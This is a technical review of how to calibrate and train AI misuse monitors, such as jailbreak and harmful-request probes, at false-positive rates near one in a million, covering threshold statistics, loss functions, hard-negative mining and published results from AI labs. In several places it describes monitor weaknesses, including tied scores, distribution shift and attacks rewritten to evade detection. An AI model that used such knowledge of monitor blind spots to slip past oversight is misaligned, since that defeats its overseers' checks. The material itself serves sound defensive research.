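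The simple rule is still used for AI monitors. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a study of guardrails for AI agents, set a threshold that allowed at most three alerts on 192 legitimate replies, which kept the FPR on those replies below 2%. The paper correctly describes this as an empirical rate. But if the replies were independent, a threshold chosen to give exactly three alerts would have about a 46% chance of a true FPR above 2%. For 95% confidence that the true FPR is below 2%, the threshold would have to produce no alerts on the 192 replies.

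### The umbrella algorithm

Tong, Feng and Li solve this by raising the threshold just enough to make a violation unlikely. They call their method an umbrella algorithm because it covers any classifier that produces a score, from logistic regression to a neural network. Its basic form has five steps.

1. Split the harmless cases at random into two parts.
2. Train the scorer on one part, together with the harmful cases.
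3. Score the n harmless cases in the other part and sort the scores from lowest, T(1), to highest, T(n).
4. For each rank k, calculate an upper bound on the probability that a threshold at T(k) has a true FPR above α:

   v(k) = Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n

5. Take the smallest k for which v(k) ≤ δ, and flag new cases that score strictly above T(k).

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from n, and δ is the risk of violation that the company will tolerate, often 5%. Since v(k) falls as k rises, the smallest acceptable k gives the lowest acceptable threshold, and therefore the highest recall this scorer can achieve under the guarantee.

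To derive the formula, let t be the score that a share α of all harmless cases exceed. The threshold T(k) violates the limit only if it is below t, which happens only if at least k of the n held-out scores are below t. Each held-out score independently has a probability of 1 − α of being below t, so the number below t follows a binomial distribution, and v(k) is the probability that this number is k or more. This bound does not depend on the shape of the score distribution, and it is exact if scores are continuous.

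It is often easier to count the held-out cases that score above the threshold, of which there are m = n − k. Then v(k) is the probability of seeing m or fewer flags in n harmless cases when the true FPR is exactly α. The algorithm chooses the largest m that keeps this probability at or below δ.

### Sample sizes at one in a million

The strictest threshold available is the highest held-out score, for which v(n) = (1 − α)ⁿ. The algorithm works only if this is at most δ, so the smallest usable sample is

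n ≥ ln δ ÷ ln(1 − α)

With α and δ both at 5%, 59 cases are enough. With α at one in a million and δ still at 5%, the minimum is 2,995,731 cases, and the threshold must be the highest score among them. Larger samples allow a few cases to score above the threshold.

| Held-out harmless cases | Flags allowed by the umbrella algorithm | Same, per million | Flags allowed by the simple rule | Chance that the simple rule breaks the limit |
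|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 0 | 0 | 3 | 65% |
| 10 million | 4 | 0.40 | 10 | 58% |
| 30 million | 20 | 0.67 | 30 | 55% |
| 100 million | 83 | 0.83 | 100 | 53% |
| 1 billion | 947 | 0.95 | 1,000 | 51% |

To support a claim of one in a million with 10 million cases, the monitor can flag at most four, a measured rate of 0.4 in a million. With 100 million cases, it can flag at most 83. The safety margin shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes about four times as much data. No amount of data fixes the simple rule, because its chance of breaking the limit only falls towards one half.

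The margin reduces recall surprisingly little. The monitor from the earlier normal model with an AUROC of 0.999 has a recall of 35% at an FPR of exactly one in a million. With 100 million held-out cases, the umbrella threshold has an average FPR of 0.84 in a million, where recall is about 34%. With 10 million cases, recall is about 30%, and with 3 million it is about 27%. With only 3 million, the threshold also depends on a single extreme score, and one time in 20 that score would be so high that recall fell below 13%. A company with access to 10 million or more cases should use them.

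Greater confidence also takes relatively little extra data, since cutting δ from 5% to 0.1% raises the minimum sample from 3.0 million to only 6.9 million. A low δ matters if the company resets its threshold often. At δ = 5%, a company that recalibrated every week on fresh data could expect to exceed the limit in two or three weeks of the year.

The published algorithm puts half of the harmless cases in each part, but the guarantee doesn't require an equal split, so a company can train on far fewer harmless cases than it uses to set the threshold. Tong, Feng and Li also describe a version that repeats the random split several times and takes a majority vote among the resulting classifiers. In their simulations, this version controlled the error and improved recall, but their proof covers only a single split.

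In medicine, the minimum sample size is often a serious obstacle, because the class that researchers most want to protect tends to be the rare one. Tong, Xia and colleagues mention a lung cancer dataset with only 31 patients in that class, when the algorithm needs 59 just to set the threshold. They make up for the missing data by assuming that the features follow normal distributions. AI companies have the opposite problem, because harmful examples are scarce and harmless ones are plentiful. A service with 100 million conversations a day receives 10 million harmless ones in under two and a half hours. The company can therefore observe the far tail directly and has little reason to rely on an assumption about its shape.

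The choice of bound matters much more at one in a million than at 5%. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes a possible calibration procedure that adds a fixed margin to the target rate:

margin = √( ln(2/δ) ÷ 2n )

This margin comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the error in an estimated distribution at every score at once, including the middle, where estimates vary most. In the far tail, it requires vastly more cases than necessary. With 100 million cases and δ at 5%, the margin is 136 in a million. Reducing it to one in a million would take about 1.8 trillion cases, or 50 years of traffic at 100 million conversations a day. The binomial calculation needs about three million because it accounts for how little counts of very rare events vary in absolute terms.

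### The link to conformal outlier detection

Conformal outlier detection uses the same ingredients to decide whether a new case belongs with a set of ordinary ones. In the split version, which Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse, the user trains a scorer on some of the data and keeps n ordinary cases for calibration. If high scores are suspicious, a new case receives the p-value

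p = (1 + number of calibration cases that score at least as high) ÷ (n + 1)

The detector flags the case when p ≤ α. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so flagging anything at an α of one in a million takes at least 999,999 calibration cases. That is a third of what the umbrella algorithm needs, because the conformal guarantee is weaker. It limits the FPR only on average over the calibration sets the user might have drawn.

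The two methods differ only in which sorted score they use as the threshold. For 10 million held-out cases and a target of one in a million:

| Rule | Flags allowed on the held-out cases | Average true FPR, per million | Chance of exceeding the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple matching | 10 | 1.1 | 58% |
| Split conformal | 9 | 1.0 | 46% |
| Umbrella, δ = 5% | 4 | 0.5 | 3% |

Controlling the FPR on average over calibration sets does little for a company that has one calibration set and applies the resulting threshold to every conversation. If that set is unlucky, the FPR stays too high until the next calibration. Bates and colleagues make the same objection and construct adjusted p-values that hold for a given calibration set with probability 1 − δ. Their adjustment covers every threshold simultaneously, so a company could choose α after looking at the results, whereas the umbrella guarantee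 covers one α fixed in advance. They trace this kind of guarantee to tolerance regions, which statisticians developed in the 1940s to contain a stated share of a population with a stated confidence.

The conformal version has an advantage when the company cares about precision. Bates and colleagues proved that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for multiple tests, limits the expected share of wrong flags when used with conformal p-values. Suppose a company wants at most half of its flags to be wrong and is considering the 180 most suspicious of 100 million conversations. The procedure would flag all 180 only if each had a p-value of at most 0.9 in a million, which requires at least 1.1 million calibration cases. This precision target therefore requires an FPR of about one in a million.

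Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compared both kinds of control on monitors that score a model's output step by step. They count a false alarm whenever any step of a harmless sequence crosses the threshold, so they calibrate on whole sequences. Control on average gave higher recall because its threshold is lower, while control with high probability gave the stronger guarantee. For high-probability control they use the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which also works for losses that aren't binary. It is slightly more conservative than the exact binomial calculation and would allow three flags in 10 million cases instead of four. In one of their experiments the target rates ran from 5% to 50%, so those results don't show how either rule behaves near one in a million.

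### Tied scores

These rules all assume that the monitor can separate the most suspicious one in a million cases from the rest. Many language-model monitors can't, because they score cases only from 1 to 10. If 2% of harmless cases receive a 10, any threshold that flags cases has an FPR of at least 2%, however much data the company collects.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) had this problem in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, even with an FPR limit of 10%. One of the monitors they built gave the top score to about a quarter of harmless agent transcripts, so no threshold could bring its FPR below about 25%. On a prompt injection test, the lowest FPRs two other monitors could reach were 63% and 86%.

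The umbrella algorithm remains valid when scores tie, but it may become useless. If the chosen T(k) is 10, the top score, the monitor flags nothing, because it flags only scores strictly above T(k). Flagging a random selection of the tied cases would restore the intended FPR but little recall. If a quarter of harmless cases get the top score and the FPR limit is one in a million, the monitor could flag only four in every million tied cases, so its recall would be at most four in a million.

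Pramod and colleagues averaged five answers for most of their monitors, which gives 46 possible scores instead of ten. This breaks some ties, but probably not the ones that matter most, which are at the top score. If the model gives a suspicious-looking but harmless case a 10 90% of the time, all five answers will be 10 in 59% of attempts.

A better solution is a continuous score, such as Martin and Roger's answer probability or the output of a probe, but rounding can recreate the ties. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI systems, the values just below 1 are about 0.004 apart, so every probability above roughly 0.998 becomes exactly 1. Recording the log-odds at higher precision avoids this. Counting the held-out cases that share the highest score is a simple check before calibration.

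### What the guarantee assumes

The binomial formula assumes that the held-out cases are independent draws. Near-identical conversations from the same users or scripts violate this assumption and make the effective sample smaller than the number of cases. The scorer must also be independent of the held-out cases. If a company tries 20 monitors on the same held-out set and keeps the one that looks best, the 5% risk no longer applies to that monitor. Dividing δ by 20 restores the guarantee but raises the minimum sample to about 6.0 million.

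The held-out cases must also come from the same distribution as the traffic the monitor will see. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured what happens when they don't. They tested a jailbreak detector that compares a prompt's internal representation with those of known benign and malicious prompts. They set its threshold for an FPR of 5% on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and ran it on real users' prompts. Its FPR on those prompts was between 12% and 27% across four language models.

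Bad luck in the calibration sample is an unlikely explanation. If the distributions matched, a threshold set this way on 200 cases would have a true FPR above 10% only about once in a hundred times. More Dolly prompts would not have helped, because they would have given a more precise estimate for the wrong distribution. The held-out cases should therefore come from recent traffic on the live service, because a guarantee for last month's conversations stops holding as users change what they send.

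Wrong labels can also distort the threshold. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) examines calibration sets that contain some outliers. If one conversation in a million is harmful, a random sample of 10 million will contain about ten harmful ones. If these stay in the calibration set, they could take up all four positions above the threshold and push it needlessly high, so staff should read the top-scoring cases before the company sets the threshold.

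Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee doesn't cover recall. If a monitor assigned scores at random, the umbrella algorithm would still find a threshold that kept its FPR below one in a million, but its recall would be just as low. Tong, Feng and Li don't claim that their method achieves the best possible recall, which would require assumptions about the data. In Schirmer and colleagues' tests on two collections of harmful conversations, false alarms stayed under control on both, but recall was close to 100% on one, where the scorer had been trained for the task, and below 80% on the other.

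Recall can also vary widely between kinds of attack at the same threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues brought the FPR closer to its target by recalibrating their detectors on real users' prompts, but some detectors missed most examples of certain kinds of jailbreak despite a high AUROC. Changing the reference examples to improve recall on one kind could reduce it on others.

As a partial remedy, Tong, Feng and Li suggest holding out some harmful cases as well and calculating binomial bounds on recall at the chosen threshold. For example, if the monitor flags 90 of 100 held-out attacks, the company can be 95% confident that recall on attacks of that kind is at least about 84%. This bound is much less reliable than the one on harmless traffic, because attackers who adapt to the monitor won't keep sending attacks of that kind.

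## Loss functions that target the highest-scoring benign cases

A correct threshold limits the false-positive rate, but recall at that threshold depends on how well the scores separate harmful cases from the few benign cases that score highest. Ordinary training puts almost no emphasis on those few cases. Several other training objectives emphasize them more, but all of them have too few examples at false-positive rates near one in a million, and their measured gains have been modest.

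### Where cross-entropy spends its effort

Most monitors learn by minimising cross-entropy. Let z be the logit, the log-odds of harm that the monitor assigns to a case. The loss is

ln(1 + eᶻ) for a harmless case, and ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ) for a harmful one

For a harmless case, the slope of this loss with respect to the logit equals p, the probability of harm that the monitor assigns. Training pushes the logit down in proportion to that slope, which is 0.5 for a borderline case and never exceeds 1, so even the worst false alarm counts at most twice as much as a borderline case.

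Borderline cases are also far more common than harmless cases that score above the one-in-a-million threshold. In the normal model of scores with an AUROC of 0.999, a monitor trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases puts its boundary at a score that 1.4% of harmless cases exceed, which is 14,000 times as many as exceed the threshold. About half of training's total push on harmless cases goes to those ranked between the top 0.6% and the top 3%, and about one part in 22,000 goes to those above the threshold.

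With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, cross-entropy would be enough, because it would recover the true likelihood ratio, which by the Neyman-Pearson lemma gives the best ranking at every threshold. But a probe is only a weighted sum, so it has to accept errors in one region to avoid them in another. Cross-entropy favors the region around an FPR of 1%, where most of its gradient comes from. A large language model is more flexible, but it still sees very few examples from the tail.

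A batch of 1,000 random harmless cases has a 0.1% chance of containing one from the highest-scoring millionth. Even a training set of a million harmless cases has a 37% chance of containing none. A new loss function can give more weight to the highest-scoring cases in the data, but it can't add missing ones, so developers also search for hard negatives, which are harmless cases that the monitor scores highly.

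### Objectives that look at the top of the ranking

Suppose the training data has m harmful cases and n harmless ones, and sort the harmless scores from the highest, s[1], downwards. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *tau-FPL*, show that maximising recall on this data with an FPR of at most α is the same as minimising

the share of harmful cases that score no higher than s[k], where k = ⌊αn⌋ + 1

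This objective depends on the harmless data only through a single score. At an α of one in a million, this is the 11th-highest score among 10 million cases, or the highest if there are fewer than a million. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the problem is NP-hard for linear scorers, even when a smooth function replaces the count of missed cases. Practical methods therefore solve an easier problem whose solution is meant to be close to the original's.

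The simplest substitute is cost weighting, which minimises

miss rate + C × FPR

with a smooth loss in place of each error count. Every C leads to some FPR, but nobody knows in advance which C leads to the desired one. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a wrong C can easily break the limit or make the monitor needlessly strict. In the normal model above, a boundary at one in a million requires a C of about 75,000. If each batch has 1,000 harmless cases, 999 batches in a thousand contain no case from the tail, and the remaining one contains a case with 75,000 times the weight of a harmful one. Such a training run would need extremely small steps to stay stable.

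Partial AUC averages recall over a chosen range of low false-positive rates:

partial AUC = (1/α) ∫ recall(u) du, from u = 0 to α

On training data, partial AUC is roughly the share of pairs in which a harmful case scores higher than one of the αn highest-scoring harmless cases. Training replaces that yes-or-no count with a smooth penalty. Partial AUC gives equal weight to equal widths of FPR, so with a range from 0 to 1 in 1,000, only a thousandth of the weight falls on rates below one in a million. Narrowing the range solves that problem but leaves very few harmless cases to learn from. Computing time can also be an obstacle. Zhang and colleagues tested a partial-AUC method that took more than a week on every dataset except the smallest, which had 270 cases.

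Stephen Boyd and colleagues introduced a more direct aim in 2012, which they called "accuracy at the top". They place the threshold at a top quantile of all the scores and train the scorer to get the cases above it right. TopPush, a faster successor, compares every harmful case with the single highest-scoring harmless one. Zhang and colleagues' method, τ-FPL, compares it with the average of the k highest:

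loss = (1/m) Σ ℓ( s(xᵢ) − (s[1] + … + s[k]) ÷ k ), with ℓ(u) = max(0, 1 − u)²

Here s(xᵢ) is the score of the i-th harmful case. τ-FPL can find the best solution to its approximate problem because the average of the k highest scores is a convex function of a linear scorer's weights, whereas the k-th highest score is not. Each training step takes time proportional to the number of cases. The approximation is at least as strict as using s[k], because the average of the k highest scores is never lower than s[k].

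At a target FPR of one in a million, with fewer than a million harmless cases, k equals 1 and τ-FPL becomes TopPush. The loss then compares every harmful case with a single case, the highest-scoring one labeled harmless. If that label is wrong, training tries to rank every harmful case above a case that is itself harmful. Zhang and colleagues' theoretical guarantee is also weak at this rate, because it lets the true FPR differ from k/n by a term of order √(ln m ÷ n), where m is the number of harmful cases and n the number of harmless ones. Ignoring constants, with 10,000 harmful cases, it would take about nine trillion harmless cases to shrink that term to one in a million.

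### Learning the penalty during training

Constrained training avoids choosing C by hand. It looks for a balance point of

miss rate + λ × (FPR − α)

Training adjusts the scorer to lower this quantity, while a second update raises λ, the Lagrange multiplier, when the FPR is above α and lowers it when the FPR is below α. Error counts have no useful gradient, so in 2017 Elad Eban and colleagues replaced them with smooth bounds in objectives of this kind. Andrew Cotter and colleagues later kept the smooth bounds for updating the scorer but used the true counts for updating λ.

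Both versions work poorly at very low false-positive rates. A smooth bound assigns some loss to every harmless case, including those well below the threshold. With a logistic bound, the average loss falls to one in a million only if typical harmless cases score about 14 logits below the threshold. Training may therefore reduce recall in order to lower the scores of cases that the monitor would never have flagged. Zhang and colleagues prove that τ-FPL's bound on the miss rate is at least as tight as the bound from this kind of convex constrained problem.

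Using the true count removes that error but leaves the sampling problem. In a batch of 1,000 harmless cases, the measured FPR is either zero or at least 1,000 times the target, so λ drifts down for around a thousand batches and then jumps. In *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints*, Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021) rejected Eban's method partly because a mini-batch is too small to estimate a very low FPR. A developer could instead estimate the FPR over a large pool of traffic between updates, but this requires scoring the pool repeatedly.

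Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest that the choice among these objectives matters less than their theory might imply. They tested linear scorers on public datasets with false-positive limits as low as 0.01%. At that limit, with the ideal threshold for each method, recall was 39.1% for both TopPush and τ-FPL and 37.6% for a cost-weighted support vector machine (SVM). When thresholds were instead chosen using held-out parts of the training data, recall fell to 27.0% for τ-FPL and 26.8% for the cost-weighted SVM. An ordinary SVM with a shifted threshold exceeded the limit about 23-fold. The thresholding procedure made far more difference here than the loss. The dataset had only 50,071 negative cases, so the 0.01% limit allowed only about five false positives, and the comparison is a weak guide to performance at a false-positive rate of one in a million.

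### A loss for one bad moment in a harmless text

Anthropic's January 2026 probes have a different tail problem, which arises within each text. A single flag blocks the rest of the answer, but the training labels say only whether the whole exchange is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to ordinary cross-entropy. The first is their averaging over neighbouring tokens, which covers the logits of the latest 16:

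z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) ÷ 16

If 15 tokens have a logit of −6 and one has a logit of +10, their average logit is −5, while a sustained harmful passage still has a high average.

The second change is a softmax weight on the loss at each position:

loss = Σ wₜ × cross-entropy(y, z̄ₜ), with wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ ÷ T) ÷ Σ exp(z̄ᵤ ÷ T)

The label y is the same for the whole exchange, and the sum in the denominator runs over every position u in the exchange. The temperature T controls how sharply the weights favour high scores. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1. A very low temperature would put all the weight on the highest-scoring position, and a very high one would weight all positions equally.

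Suppose a harmless text has 1,000 scored positions, of which ten have a smoothed logit of +4 and the rest −6. An equally weighted average of the losses is about 0.04, because the 990 good predictions dilute the ten bad ones. With softmax weights, the ten bad positions carry 99.6% of the weight and the loss is about 4.0. Softmax weighting better matches deployment, where one confident false alarm is enough to get a harmless answer flagged, however low the other scores are.

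The weighting also helps with harmful texts that begin innocently. If two exchanges share a harmless opening and only one turns harmful, ordinary cross-entropy pulls the prediction for the opening towards 50%, because the same words appear under both labels. Softmax weighting gives the opening almost no weight as long as its logits are low, so the probe can score it as harmless with almost no penalty and raise its score only when the harmful part appears. Weighting positions by the absolute size of the logit would lose this advantage, because it would penalise the probe for giving the opening a strongly negative logit.

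The ablation used about 7,000 jailbreak exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. Each probe's threshold gave a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat. Either change alone lowered the attack success rate, and both together lowered it further. The combination also beat two losses based on the highest score so far in the text, which Anthropic had used for its first Constitutional Classifiers. A window of around 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or longer windows did worse. The full probe, which reads every layer of the model, let through about 1.4% of attacks.

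These results support the loss at an FPR of about 0.1%, but they don't show that it targets the most suspicious one in a million harmless texts. The softmax weight shifts the gradient between positions in the same text, but each harmless text still contributes one loss, whose slope levels off as the score rises. As in the earlier arithmetic for cross-entropy, a harmless text whose highest-scoring passage has a logit of +11 affects training barely more than one at +4. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than their external classifiers did.

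### Requiring more evidence before a flag

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with several Anthropic co-authors, examines those errors. It argues that softmax weighting behaves much like taking a maximum, so a few technical terms can still dominate the decision. Their probe averages the eight highest window scores in a text, and they train it with cross-entropy on that average. A harmless text therefore gets a high loss only if several windows score high.

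To discourage isolated spikes, they add a penalty on the variance of the window scores, with more weight on high-scoring windows. The penalty applies only to harmless texts, because a harmful conversation may have dangerous passages far apart. He and colleagues tested the changes separately on chemical-weapons requests. The scores below are logAUC, in per cent.

| Training loss | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
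|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax-weighted, as in January | 78.9 | 73.5 | 76.4 |
| Eight highest windows | 81.0 | 75.5 | 77.6 |
| Same, with variance penalty on harmless texts | 81.7 | 76.2 | 78.1 |
| Same, with variance penalty on all texts | 81.0 | 74.7 | 77.0 |

The ranking is the same for all three models, but the gains are only two to three points. On Llama, the standard deviation between training runs was as large as the gain. Changing the probe's input had a bigger effect in this domain. Taking activations from the model's MLP layers instead of the residual stream (the running sum to which every layer adds) gained 6.6 to 12 points.

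He and colleagues' headline result is a 35.55% relative improvement in recall at an FPR of 1%. That FPR is far above one in a million, and one of their main tests had only 11,000 harmless conversations, too few to measure a rate much below one in 10,000. The eight-window requirement is also weaker than it sounds, because neighbouring windows overlap. Eight of them can cover as few as 23 tokens, so one dense technical sentence could supply them all. He and colleagues acknowledge that performance still deteriorates in long professional conversations full of specialist terms.

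### Google's choice of asymmetric weights

Google trains its probes with plain cross-entropy and accounts for the cost of false positives afterwards. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They choose the threshold that minimises a weighted average of error rates, with these weights:

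- 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic
- 5 for missed attacks
- 2 for false positives on hard negatives, in this case harmless security questions that resemble attacks

Ordinary traffic has a high weight because attacks are rare, and hard negatives have a low one because Google considers an occasional flag on them acceptable. The validation data contains no hard negatives, so the threshold depends only on the weights of 50 and 5. The hard-negative weight of 2 matters only when Kramár and colleagues compare finished monitors on the test data. They also train each probe from 100 random starting points and keep the version with the lowest weighted validation error. The unequal weights therefore affect which version they select but not how any of them is trained.

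With weights of 50 on the FPR and 5 on recall, lowering the FPR by one percentage point is worth losing ten points of recall, so the best threshold is where the likelihood ratio equals 10. In the normal model with an AUROC of 0.999, that threshold gives an FPR of about 0.3%. Google's five best probes had FPRs between 0.1% and 0.7% on ordinary coding requests. In the same model, an FPR of one in a million would require a ratio of about 75,000 instead of 10.

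An earlier version of Google's metric gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. For one probe design, this lowered the FPR on ordinary requests from 0.5% to 0.11%. It also raised the share of missed attacks from 11% to 18% on short, direct requests, and from 51% to 70% on requests that a language model had rewritten to evade detection. Kramár and colleagues raised the weight to 5 because they considered the misses too frequent. They also tried a hard limit on the FPR, the Neyman-Pearson approach, but found it confusing because the metric jumped whenever a monitor crossed the limit.

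A threshold can't improve the ranking of cases, so Google's method and a tail-focused loss could be used together. He and colleagues trained one of Google's probe designs on their own chemical data, which allows a partial comparison. The Google probe's logAUC was four to nine points lower than the softmax-weighted probe's. This favours Anthropic's loss, but the two probes also differ in architecture. Handling long inputs mattered far more on Google's own data, where inputs ran to about a million tokens, than in He and colleagues' tests.

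### Malware detection at a few errors per million

Antivirus software has needed very low false-positive rates for decades, and it has much larger public test sets than AI monitoring. Nguyen and colleagues used a collection of 20 million program files from the security company Sophos, with a test set of 2.8 million harmless files and 1.4 million malicious ones. They chose thresholds on separate validation data, aiming for 90% of each target FPR to leave a margin. The table gives results for two ensembles, each averaging the scores of five models of the same kind.

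| Target FPR, per million | Neural networks: actual FPR, per million | Recall | Decision trees: actual FPR, per million | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8,664 | 97.8% | 11,750 | 80.6% |
| 1,000 | 970 | 94.4% | 1,493 | 52.6% |
| 100 | 89 | 90.2% | 43 | 23.0% |
| 10 | 4.2 | 80.2% | 3.9 | 9.9% |

The neural networks still detected four fifths of the malware at about four false positives per million. The decision trees detected only a tenth, although the two ensembles' AUROCs, 0.998 and 0.984, look similar. The normal model predicts a recall of only 38% for the neural networks at that rate, so lowering the FPR can reduce recall much less than the model predicts. For the decision trees, it predicts about 8%, close to the actual result.

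Averaging the scores of several networks improved recall without changing the training loss. At an actual FPR of 10 in a million, a single neural network had an expected recall of 69%, compared with 80% for the best ensemble, whose five networks differed only in their random starting points. Across models and datasets, ensembles improved the AUC below an FPR of 0.1% by a median of 11%, but the ordinary AUC by only 0.4%. Averaging probably helps because many extreme scores for harmless files are quirks of one training run, and these cancel out across runs.

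Nguyen and colleagues also optimised recall at the target FPR directly. They adjusted each file's score according to how uncertain the ensemble was, using a handful of extra parameters:

adjusted score = score + a × (disagreement between models) + b × (average uncertainty within each model)

They tuned a and b by trial and error on the entire validation set. This didn't require gradients, so they needed neither smooth approximations nor small batches. The gains were statistically significant but small. At the target false-positive rate of 10 in a million, the neural networks' recall rose from 80.2% to at most 80.5%. A company could combine several monitors the same way, since the method requires only a large set of scored traffic.

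The lowest row of the table depends on very few errors. The neural networks' rate of 4.2 in a million comes from 12 flagged harmless files, so the true rate could plausibly be from two to seven in a million. Nguyen and colleagues warn that results are unreliable when the test-set size times the desired FPR is below 100. Their test at 10 in a million falls below that threshold, and a test at one in a million would need 100 million files to meet it. The decision trees exceeded the target of 1,000 in a million by about half, far more than sampling noise would explain, which suggests that the test files differed from the validation files.

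Malware detection is easier in one important respect, because the researchers had millions of labelled malicious files, whereas an AI company has few real attempts to get help with a weapon. The 2026 experiments on AI probes measured recall at far higher false-positive rates, about 0.1% in Anthropic's tests and 1% in He and colleagues'. The malware results show that a learned classifier can achieve high recall at a few false positives per million, but they don't show that a conversation monitor can.

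### Scaling laws for probes

If more labels or larger models reliably improved probes, a company might reach a lower FPR without any special loss. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) measured how probe error, E = 1 − AUROC, depends on the number of labels and model size. They built six datasets of paired examples that differ only in the words that decide the label, and trained probes on 20 models from five families, using 32 to a million labels.

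With plenty of labels, the error falls as a power of model size:

E(N) = A × N^(−β)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. With D labels, a probe of Anthropic's design has an error of about

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B ÷ (B + D√N)

The error starts at 0.5, which is chance, and approaches the floor E(N) as labels accumulate. Larger models get there with fewer labels. These are the fitted values for the Qwen2.5 family, whose models range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters:

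| Task | A | Exponent β | Error after doubling model size | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 0.054 | 0.412 | × 0.75 | 112 |
| Sycophancy | 0.115 | 0.411 | × 0.75 | 1,326 |
| Truth of a statement | 0.147 | 0.216 | × 0.86 | 3,427 |
| Jailbreak | 0.172 | 0.207 | × 0.87 | 2,135 |
| Prompt injection | 0.093 | 0.189 | × 0.88 | 111 |
| Policy violation | 0.129 | 0.162 | × 0.89 | 2,388 |

The exponent also varies between model families, from 0.10 to 0.41 on the truth task, so a developer must refit the law for each family. When Wu and Wei fitted the law to smaller models and used it to forecast a probe's error one model size up, 72% of the forecasts were off by no more than 0.02. That is accurate enough to help decide whether to collect more labels, since the fitted curves usually flatten well before a million labels.

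No one has tested whether the law predicts performance at a very low FPR. It predicts AUROC, which barely depends on the far tail, so a probe could follow the law perfectly and still have near-zero recall at an FPR of one in a million. The ranking of probe designs could also reverse in the tail. Wu and Wei compared designs only by AUROC, and found that a simple probe on the last token did better with few labels and Anthropic's design did better with many.

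The datasets are also much harder than ordinary traffic, because every harmless example is a near copy of a harmful one. Extrapolating the general-harm law, an AUROC of 0.999 would require a model with about 16 trillion parameters, but this figure reflects the difficulty of the pairs more than the prospects for live monitors. Wu and Wei's existing test sets each have 18,000 examples of each label, enough to check the trend only down to an FPR of perhaps 1 in 1,000.

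## Benign examples that look harmful, and errors in the labels

To lower its false-positive rate, a monitor needs training examples of the harmless conversations that it wrongly flags. Developers can find these in live traffic or write imitations. When the false-positive rate is near one in a million, real examples are scarce and mixed with so many truly harmful conversations that a few wrong labels can spoil the training data or lead developers to set the threshold wrongly.

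### Hard-negative mining

Hard-negative mining collects these examples in a loop:

1. Run the current monitor on a large sample of recent traffic.
2. Sort the conversations by score and take the ones at the top.
3. Have people, or a stronger model, label each one as harmful or harmless.
4. Add the conversations to the training data with those labels and retrain the monitor.
5. Run the new monitor on fresh traffic and repeat, because it will make different mistakes.

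The threshold must then come from traffic that played no part in the loop.

Each round needs more traffic as the monitor improves. The table shows what it takes to find 1,000 false positives on the example service with 100 million conversations a day, if one conversation in a million is harmful and recall stays at 90%.

| FPR of the current monitor | Traffic needed | Harmful conversations also flagged |
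|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million conversations (14 minutes) | 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 million (1 day) | 90 |
| 1 in a million | 1 billion (10 days) | 900 |

A service with a hundredth of this traffic would need almost three years for the last row. Developers can get more examples by including harmless conversations that score just below the threshold, though the monitor already classifies those correctly.

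Labelling also becomes harder. In the last row, a developer who skipped the third step and treated every high-scoring conversation as harmless would get a set of hard negatives that was 47% harmful. Search-engine researchers have a similar problem when they use high-ranking passages not marked as relevant as negatives, since many of those passages are relevant. The survey *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026) warns that training on these mislabelled passages "punishes the model for correct predictions". It reports one comparison in which dealing with them raised a retrieval score from 81.9 to 84.1.

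*ARHN* (2026) describes filtering out negatives that are too hard as one remedy in search. This would be a poor choice for a monitor because it would remove the conversations the monitor most needs to learn from. A person or a stronger model has to read them instead.

*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for reducing this reading for agent monitors. In the paper's four test settings, between 39% and 58% of alarms were false, and the monitors' scores did not separate them from the genuine ones. The method starts with unflagged agent runs known to be safe. These may look different from the safe runs that the monitor flags, so the method shifts the unflagged runs' internal representations towards the monitor's decision boundary. It then ranks the alarms so that reviewers first see those most likely to be false.

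Reviewers who had time to read only 5% of the alarms would find a third more false alarms with this method than with the best rival method. But the four settings had only 510 alarms in total, so 5% is about 25 alarms and the gain is only a few cases.

### Synthetic near-misses

Developers can also write hard negatives or have a language model write them. A minimal pair is two conversations that differ only in the detail that makes one harmful, so a monitor can't tell them apart by topic or vocabulary.

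Martin and Roger used a similar idea to generate training data about cyberattacks. A language model generated 200 scenarios and ten kinds of user who could plausibly have either good or bad intentions. It then wrote up to 15 dialogues for each combination of user, scenario and label, for a total of 53,333. Since each kind of user appears with both labels, the monitor can't learn to flag security professionals as a group. However, Martin and Roger instructed the model to keep the scenarios out of grey areas, where a live monitor is likely to make many of its mistakes.

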